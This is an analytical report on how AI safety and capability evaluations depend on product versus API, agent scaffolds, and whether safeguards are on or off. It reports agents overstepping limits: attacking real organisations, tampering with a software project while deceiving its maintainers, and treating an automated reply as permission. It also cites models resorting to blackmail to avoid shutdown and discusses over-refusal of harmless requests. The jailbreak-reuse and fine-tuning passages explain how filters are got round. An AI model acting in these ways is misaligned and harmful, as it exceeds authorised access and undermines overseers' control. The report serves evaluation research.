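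| Comparison | Amount of evidence | Which looked safer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, delusions | 14 conversations each way | ChatGPT, mainly in the early turns |
| GPT-5, delusions | 14 conversations each way | API, but possibly by chance |
| Gemini and ChatGPT, sensitive statements | 100 pairs of replies per model | Website more guarded, but human judges saw almost no difference |
| Four chatbots, injured user | One story, 30 replies per version | Apps for asking about safety; API for medical advice, compared with voice mode |
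| Grok 4, pseudo-science, November 2025 | One claim | API |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, pseudo-science, February 2026 | One claim, 15 website replies | Website, but apparently through a malfunction |
| Gemini 3 Pro, pseudo-science, February 2026 | One claim | API |
| Seven models, hostility scores | 15 volunteers | API |

Products are not always safer than their APIs. Grok's website gave a pseudo-scientific claim far more credit than Grok 4's API did in November 2025, and the voice modes were less likely to send an injured user to a doctor. In the benchmark results described earlier, several apps were also much more likely than their APIs to take the user's side in a quarrel.

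The product may usually be safer than the API in obvious crises. ChatGPT referred people to help far more often than GPT-4o did through the API, and Claude's app asked about an injured user's safety when its API did not. Companies have good reason to add protections for these situations. But they also design consumer products to be friendly, which may make the products less likely to contradict a user. A product could therefore be better than the API at recognizing an emergency but less likely to resist a user's bad idea. That would fit several of these results, but no study has tested it directly.

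The GPT-4o result is the strongest of the five studies, because the gap was large, the endpoint was meant to match the product, and the conversations resembled real ones. The questionnaire study is too small and uneven to support either side. The tests of the injured user and the pseudo-scientific claim collected many replies but used only one scenario each. They can disprove the claim that the API and app always behave alike, but they can't estimate how often the two differ. Lipphardt and colleagues used a much broader sample of 100 statements, and their study's main weakness is that the judges could not agree on what they saw.

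These results make it hard to adjust an API finding for the product. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model on ChatGPT's free plan, kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals. ChatGPT's referral score was 40 times the API's for GPT-4o but about half the API's for GPT-5, so we can't infer from either comparison whether Luna is more or less persistent in ChatGPT.

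Comparisons within one API study may carry over to the apps better than absolute rates do. GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4o also appeared in ChatGPT, so the very large difference in persistence between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 may well appear in their apps. In *SAFE-Teen*, when the chatbot had no teen-aware prompt, pushback from the simulated teenager raised failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points. The apps may start from a different failure rate, but their extra layers would have to respond specifically to pushback to remove that increase. Typing a few dozen conversations into each app by hand would be enough to check for differences as large as the one between Gemini and Claude.

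## What do tools and agent software add to a model's measured abilities and risks?

A language model only produces text. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that finds commands in that text, carries them out and puts the results into the model's next input. The scaffold also determines which information from earlier steps the model can use, because it controls what goes into the input at each step. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

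### Four ways to put a question to a model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared four simple set-ups that follow common patterns. Gringras also co-wrote the audit of outdated models described earlier. The BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber can illustrate how the set-ups work. It has three answer options: the grandfather, the grandson, or that it can't be determined.

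In a *direct call*, the software sends the question and its options to the model once and takes the reply as the answer.

A *reason-and-act loop*, or ReAct, lets the model take several steps. The model writes a thought and requests an action, such as a web search. The scaffold performs the action and returns the result, and the model then continues or answers.

*Several cooperating agents* are often a single model that the scaffold calls repeatedly with different instructions. In Gringras's version, one agent drafts an answer and a second checks it for bias, flattery, danger and factual errors. The first may then revise its draft once.

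In *map-reduce*, one model call breaks the question into smaller ones, separate workers each answer one without seeing the original, and a final call combines their answers. A worker on the Uber question might receive a summary of the scene and be asked who seemed uneasy with the phone, without knowing that "can't be determined" was an option.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules by acting. The score depends on whether they finish and how few actions they need compared with human players.

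In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best scores on the same private set of games were 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ in memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

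The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings, so a comparison at each setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with no reasoning as with the most reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every reasoning setting.

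OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) uses the attempts of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to explain why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

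According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. Astra's 62.7% is therefore the score to compare with a rival's, if the rival's score also comes from the Standard harness. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can achieve.

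News coverage often mixed up the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the site's own launch report made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement and can't be credited to the Provider Adapter.

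The higher score is probably also closer to what people get from OpenAI's products, because OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A programmer whose own software discards the reasoning may get results closer to the lower score. Neither score measures Codex itself, which can also write and run code. In a separate set-up that allowed the model to write and run code, Astra built its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats the results from that set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

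### Three scaffolds on everyday tasks

Puzzle games may exaggerate the importance of memory. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, compared scaffolds on more ordinary work. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps to answer them. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each.

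The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner listed the next steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater accepted the answer or sent it back. In the third, a planner wrote one complete plan and an executor followed it. The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions, leaving out attempts that failed because of a technical fault affecting Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
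|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A different model ranks first with each scaffold. The difference between scaffolds is largest for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 28 points higher with a planner, actor and rater than with ReAct.

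That gap shrinks to 14 points if the failed attempts count as wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 then moves ahead of Opus in the middle column. The fault occurred in runs where the software had already trimmed a long history, so the failed attempts may have been harder than average, and leaving them out may overstate the two planning scaffolds' scores.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two also had a separate planner, so the gap for Opus could come from either the tools or the planner. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, Opus's scores differed by about one point. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the version that had a rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without one. The arrangement of the calls can matter a lot, but no arrangement was best for every model.

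Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. This was true within the Claude family on the 53 easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. However, all the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and a separate planner might add less to a model that already plans in its own reasoning.

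In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score with one scaffold is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. For this reason, as Starace notes, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds.

### Smaller average effects on safety scores

Gringras examined whether scaffolds change safety scores as much. The study tested six models as they stood in February 2026: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered 2,617 test items from four safety benchmarks in all four set-ups. After exclusions, 60,112 scored replies remained. The excluded replies included all those recorded for Gemini 3 Pro on one benchmark, because an older Gemini model had produced them.

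With direct calls, 75.9% of replies counted as safe. ReAct and the set-up with a critic each lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe reply for every 14 questions.

"Safe" means something different on each benchmark, and map-reduce did not lower the score on all of them.

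| Benchmark | What counts as a safe reply | Direct call | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The correct answer, not a common misconception | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| BBQ | The correct answer, without relying on a stereotype | 90.8% | about 82% |
| Sycophancy | An answer that doesn't simply match the user's views | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Answering harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones | 74.5% | 82.9% |

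The improvement in the last row does not necessarily mean greater safety. Three-quarters of those 500 requests are harmless but sound dangerous, so a system can raise its score by refusing less. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of the harmless requests with map-reduce, down from 57.1% in a direct call. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests, down from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The critic's small average effect also hides larger ones. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer. In a follow-up experiment, a strict instruction to check for bias made the models say more often that such questions couldn't be answered. A critic that checks for bias can therefore make a system less useful without making it fairer.

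The result for ReAct was near zero because this version had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search within the question, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. In the other runs the loop ended after one call, so the test was close to a direct call with longer instructions. We can infer little from this result about an agent that searches the web or edits files.

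### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before the question reached the workers. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, Gringras found markers of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the call that splits the question. The markers appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call received the original question with its options, but had to choose among them using answers from workers that had rarely received them.

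To measure how much this mattered, Gringras gave every worker the options again, with an instruction to consider them, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. The missing options probably explain much of the drop, though the added instruction may also have helped. A small test with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, supports this explanation. When LangChain's workers could see the original question, DeepSeek lost 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce.

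The format of a question can change a safety score even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, while the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, was 9.2 points lower. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with answer options and Opus without them.

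These differences partly reflect the scoring. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, but another language model judged the open ones and may have been more or less strict. The samples were also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA. Still, the differences of about 5 to 20 points are large compared with the average effects of ReAct and the critic.

Scores rose when Gringras removed the answer options altogether but fell when map-reduce removed them only for the workers. In the open version, any reasonable answer could count as safe, whereas the map-reduce system still had to pick a listed option at the end, and its workers may have answered a slightly different question. The 7.3-point drop applies to these benchmarks when they are run through this scaffold. It does not show that a business using map-reduce to summarise contracts will get 7.3 points more harmful output, because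 its users rarely send multiple-choice questions.

### Opposite changes in different models

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. Individual models changed far more, as Gringras's results show.

| Model | All benchmarks: change with map-reduce | Sycophancy: direct call | Sycophancy: map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
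| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no valid data | no valid data |

A higher sycophancy score means the model agreed with the user less often. Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average.

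One possible reason is that the models kept different details when they split up the question. In each item, a user describes themselves, often including their politics, and then asks for an opinion. Opus included the user's leanings, values or opinions in its smaller questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Opus scored 46.0% without these details, close to its result in a direct call, and 18.7% with them. Llama 4 scored 35.8% without them and 12.4% with them. Splitting the question may therefore have helped Llama 4 by hiding the user's views from the workers, and harmed Opus by repeating them. This remains a guess, because Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways.

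Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the results, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result does not depend on that model.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This comparison understates the importance of scaffolds. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they will always account for much of the variation, and when a scaffold raises some models' scores and lowers others', the changes nearly cancel out in its average effect. A company that runs only Opus needs to know about the 15.5 points that Opus lost.

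### The case against questionnaires for agents

All of these tests ask a system for answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent will do. They have in mind tests that describe a situation in a few lines, ask a model what it would do or what would be right, and treat the reply as a measure of safety or ethics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

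1. A test measures a broad trait such as safety only if its results correspond to behaviour in real use.
2. Developers put models into scaffolds and use them in many situations, so a model's answers would have to correspond to its behaviour in all the relevant ones.
3. An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its possible actions, its interaction with the world and its internal processing.
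4. The available evidence suggests that these differences change behaviour.
5. Until someone demonstrates the correspondence, a questionnaire should not count as a measure of an agent's safety.

Psychologists accept the first premise for people. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly are more outgoing. The second premise is also reasonable for tests presented as measures of safety in general. It does not apply to tests presented only as measures of whether a model can predict human moral judgements, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt.

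They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that works inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model would read that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answer whether it will. A real agent would learn of the replacement from a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice the chance to copy itself without being offered it as an option. It could act only through a series of commands, each of which might look harmless, and it would see the result of each command before choosing the next. Its scaffold might also supply a memory and prompt it to plan.

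The evidence that these differences change behaviour is uneven. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which small changes of wording alter a model's answers. That is good reason to distrust a single answer, but agents are sensitive to wording too, so it doesn't show that questionnaires make them look safer than they are. They also cite large gains in ability from tools and scaffolds. Those gains show that an agent could do more harm, but not that it is more willing to. In another study they cite, agents from all the leading companies resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. This result would be evidence against questionnaires only if the same models had given reassuring answers to one.

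Direct comparisons of chat and agent behaviour are more persuasive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a prompt designed to defeat their refusals. Kumar and colleagues found similar results for agents that control a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat.

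### Do the small average effects answer this argument?

Gringras's benchmarks do not test harmful action, so the fairly stable average safety scores under ReAct and the critic do not show that a model would act safely as an agent. Every set-up ended with an answer to a question, and no model could send an email, delete a file or copy itself. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's terms, the experiment mostly varied the internal processing and, with map-reduce, the inputs. It left out the wider range of actions and the interaction with the world, which matter most for an agent that can do damage.

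The results weaken the claim that any scaffold will make a model's safety scores unreliable. If a product only answers questions and a critic checks its drafts, the score from direct calls is a reasonable first estimate of the average. The company behind the product would still have to test its own model, because GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ with the critic, while the average over all models and benchmarks barely changed.

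In another way, the results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Removing the answer options can raise a sycophancy score by almost 20 points and change which model does best, so the score is an uncertain predictor of how a model will behave even in other conversations. Using it to predict what an agent will do with a company's email account is harder still.

A better test would present the same situation to many models twice, once as a question and once as a task in an isolated environment where the agent could take the harmful step. If the models that gave the worst answers also behaved worst, questionnaires would be an easy way to find out which agents need closer testing, even if they got the exact rates wrong. The comparisons of chat and agents come close to this test, but they concern requests that a model can refuse, not its predictions about its own behaviour. Most developers of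 agent products publish no safety results, so buyers often have only the model's scores to judge by. Those scores may help them choose a model that gives less biased answers, but they are not evidence that an agent with access to customer records will not touch records it shouldn't.

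## Should a model be tested with its safeguards on or off?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model did on a test of writing code to prove that a software flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted security professionals. The 92% figure is the better guide to what Astra could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards, and the 2.4% figure is the better guide to what an ordinary customer would get.

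Testers can switch safeguards off to different degrees. They may use a helpful-only model, but more often they turn off the filters around the finished model, which can still refuse requests on its own.

Those refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's tests has 156 questions about errors in biological laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If OpenAI adjusted the score by leaving out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, which was based on human experts' performance, so the refusals didn't change the conclusion. On a harder test, refusals could have kept a capable model's score below the warning level.

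### The case for switching them off

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that a company must plan for the worst case. They reason that someone who defeats the safeguards gets the abilities of the model underneath, so the company needs to know what those abilities are before it decides how well to guard them.

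By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a way around the safeguards in every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Over several generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many forbidden requests) had risen from minutes to several hours. That much work would deter a casual user but not a criminal gang. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

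Customers can also remove safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Bowen and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Google allowed this for Gemini 1.5 without restricting the examples, so a customer could easily train the model to stop refusing requests.

Other customers, such as the vetted professionals in OpenAI's test, never have the full set of safeguards. OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks Astra for actions its user did not intend, but not on Chat Completions, one of its older APIs. A test of ChatGPT would therefore include a protection that programmers who use that API lack.

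Stolen or openly released weights carry none of the company's filters or account monitoring. The refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has them can try to undo it. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off is therefore close to testing the product. FAR.AI calls the difference between the official model and the more dangerous version without safeguards a "safety gap", and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the gap is growing. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection. AISI found that this worked on open-weight models of proteins, though not necessarily against later fine-tuning.

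Even this test may underestimate the worst case. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, points out that a company could train a special version to excel at one dangerous task, and that companies usually don't test such versions. A well-funded thief could train a stolen model the same way.

### The case for leaving them on

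Ordinary users never interact with the helpful-only model. They need to know whether the safeguards stop harmful requests and how many harmless ones they also block. A test without safeguards can't measure either.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. According to OpenAI's system card, it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol, an increase that legitimate users such as biology students might notice.

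Some weaknesses exist only in the product. In July 2025, the American testing centre CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the testers found two security flaws in the software that at first looked harmless because the product's other protections seemed to block their use. By combining the flaws with a weakness in the agent itself, the testers got past those protections about half the time. Testing the model or the software alone would have missed part of this attack.

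This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, considers it useful to test safeguards both one at a time, to find which one needs repair, and together, to catch failures like this one. The test also has to use the product being evaluated, because the comparisons described earlier suggest that a company may moderate its API and its chat app differently.

Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish both results, because a result with safeguards off means something different depending on the result with them on. They describe four combinations:

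| Safeguards off: can the model do serious harm? | Safeguards on: does it refuse? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It can probably release the model, even with open weights |
| No | No | It may release this model, but should fix the safeguards before building a stronger one |
| Yes | Yes | It may offer access through an API, but should guard the weights and restrict fine-tuning |
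| Yes | No | It should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

One objection to running both tests is that a single good result is enough. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, its refusals on that subject hardly matter, so a company could stop testing. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will want working safeguards when a later model can help. This is a good reason for a developer to run both tests, but a weaker reason for a regulator to hold back the current model.

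### Why 60% and 2% may not make 1.2%

Suppose a model with its safeguards off succeeds at a harmful task in 60% of attempts, and a filter misses 2% of attempts. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 1.2% for the deployed system, but this is correct only if the filter also misses 2% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

The multiplication assumes that the two are independent, meaning that the filter is just as likely to miss an attempt that would succeed as one that would fail. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the model succeeds in 600 and the filter misses 20. With independence, 12 of those 20 are successes, which gives a rate of 1.2%. If all 20 are successes, the rate is 2%, and if none are, it is zero. On the tester's own list of attempts, the rate therefore can't exceed 2%, even if the independence assumption is wrong.

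A persistent attacker isn't limited to that list. Even if each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.988ⁿ, which is 11% after ten attempts, 50% after 58 and 70% after 100.

The attacker can also learn which wordings get past the filter. If 2% do, someone trying wordings at random has an even chance of finding one within 35 tries. If that wording keeps working, the attacker can reuse it for later requests, and the success rate returns to the unfiltered 60% per attempt. The 2% no longer applies because it was an average over many wordings, and the attacker has stopped using most of them.

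The error is far greater for a harmful project that needs help at several stages. If the filter had a separate 2% chance of missing each of five requests, all five would get through about three times in a billion, but with a reusable wording, all five might get through every time. OpenAI worries less about a single reply that slips past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker seeking a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help. That reasoning holds only if the attacker can't reuse a jailbreak, which is presumably why OpenAI gives universal jailbreaks special attention.

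Other effects help the company. A wording strange enough to fool the filter may also confuse the model, so that it succeeds in fewer than 60% of attempts. OpenAI checks for this loss of ability when it rates how serious a jailbreak is. A company can also close accounts, and if it did so after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account would have an 18% chance of finding a gap in the first ten tries. Many attackers could open another account, though.

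The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of combining several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. This works best if the same trick does not defeat them all, which is why OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biological requests separately from its filters.

OpenAI also reports a more useful figure than an average per attempt. In one set of jailbreak tests, an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. But OpenAI runs these tests without the product's other safeguards, so they don't measure the product's failure rate either. To assess the product, OpenAI tested the model and safeguards together. Its own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

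### Which developers published both results?

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published detailed results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) extended the review to some newer models that July.

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
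| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with few details |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One general statement, which does not make clear what Meta tested | Same statement |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic results only |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No | No |

The team also showed how the two results could be used together. It gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry related to weapons, then 39 questions that were more openly dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous questions, and the other three with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 therefore scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o was much more likely to comply when a question was dangerous.

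The researchers describe this as a demonstration. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the finished models to answer. Their verdicts also depend on an arbitrary limit. If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before release, but if scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models might have been fit for release.

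OpenAI still publishes both kinds of result. Its card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of helpful-only versions and separate results for refusals, filters and resistance to jailbreaks. The models in the table are all old now, so the gaps at Anthropic and Google in 2025 don't show what either company publishes today.

Outside testers have better access than they used to. Bowen and colleagues found that governments and independent groups mostly tested models with the safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them no other version. By 2026, AISI could switch off the cyber filters on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it did so in the tests described below.

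### Fable and Mythos

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the counterpart of Claude Fable 5.2 that Anthropic offers only to verified organisations. The two differ mainly in their safeguards, so testing Mythos is a natural way to investigate what Fable could do without its safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI gave a hacking exercise to seven models, including the earlier Mythos 5, in 122 runs. It left the internet connected and turned off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers, but a human reviewer stopped it.

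If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are related in the same way as their successors, Fable probably has the abilities that Mythos showed here, so its customers and everyone else have reason to care how well Anthropic's safeguards work. The test is much weaker evidence of how often Fable would behave similarly. Going by the figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but those runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material left by an earlier one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits.

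AISI says that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication that they behave similarly outside tests. The result may be more relevant to a verified organisation that uses Mythos with fewer safeguards than to a Fable customer, but even that organisation would not have had AISI's configuration.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI next tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly, this time in a simulation and again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task, while Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly. It often asked for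 permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT will attack someone in public use, because few people give it hacking exercises and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

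The comparison with Sol is more informative, because AISI tested both models, but it conflicts with OpenAI's findings. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming but overstep its limits more on difficult hacking tasks. It is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start and fail to finish. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a buyer who wants Astra for ordinary programming, though the company has an interest in that result, and AISI's is more relevant to one who wants it for security testing.

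Neither result measures how well the public product would stop such an attack. OpenAI's monitor can pause a conversation when Astra appears to exceed its instructions, but the company admits the monitor may miss some cases or react after the harm has happened.

In December 2026, AISI published a test of ability in which it told models to attack a simulated company network. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed (11 and 12 respectively), while Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution, including that AISI had disabled the safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation,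 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Haigh still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which is a sensible use of a test with the safeguards off. Someone with a ChatGPT account can't expect the same help with an attack, but a company protecting its network has to allow for attackers who get around the safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also believes the models can do more than it saw in testing.

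### Harm caused by the tests themselves

AISI found no lasting damage from its July exercise, but the agents had acted against people who hadn't agreed to take part. Other tests did more harm that month. Agents from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations, after someone misconfigured a test environment. Help Net Security's account doesn't establish whether relaxed safeguards contributed to those two cases, so AISI's exercise provides the clearest evidence on that point.

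Simon Willison found AISI's result entirely unsurprising because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI had to disable the filters to measure the models' full abilities, but it could more easily have avoided unrestricted internet access. It had allowed this access so that agents could download tools, and admits that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls and monitoring during each run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the December test ran without internet access.

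In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) argues that testers may relax the safeguards they want to study but must keep a separate outer barrier that protects the rest of the world. This barrier can be simple. For example, a rule that blocks internet access works even if no one understands what the agent is planning. Lu also recommends that testers be able to stop any work an agent has handed to other programs, since that work may continue after the agent stops.

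Companies that create a helpful-only model for testing take on a further risk, because it would be more useful to a thief than the finished model. Bowen and colleagues accept this objection and answer it with strict limits on who can use the model. Containment also weakens the evidence, because an agent cut off from the internet has fewer ways to do harm than one in a real office and may more easily work out that it is being tested.

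## Is the version that was tested the version people get?

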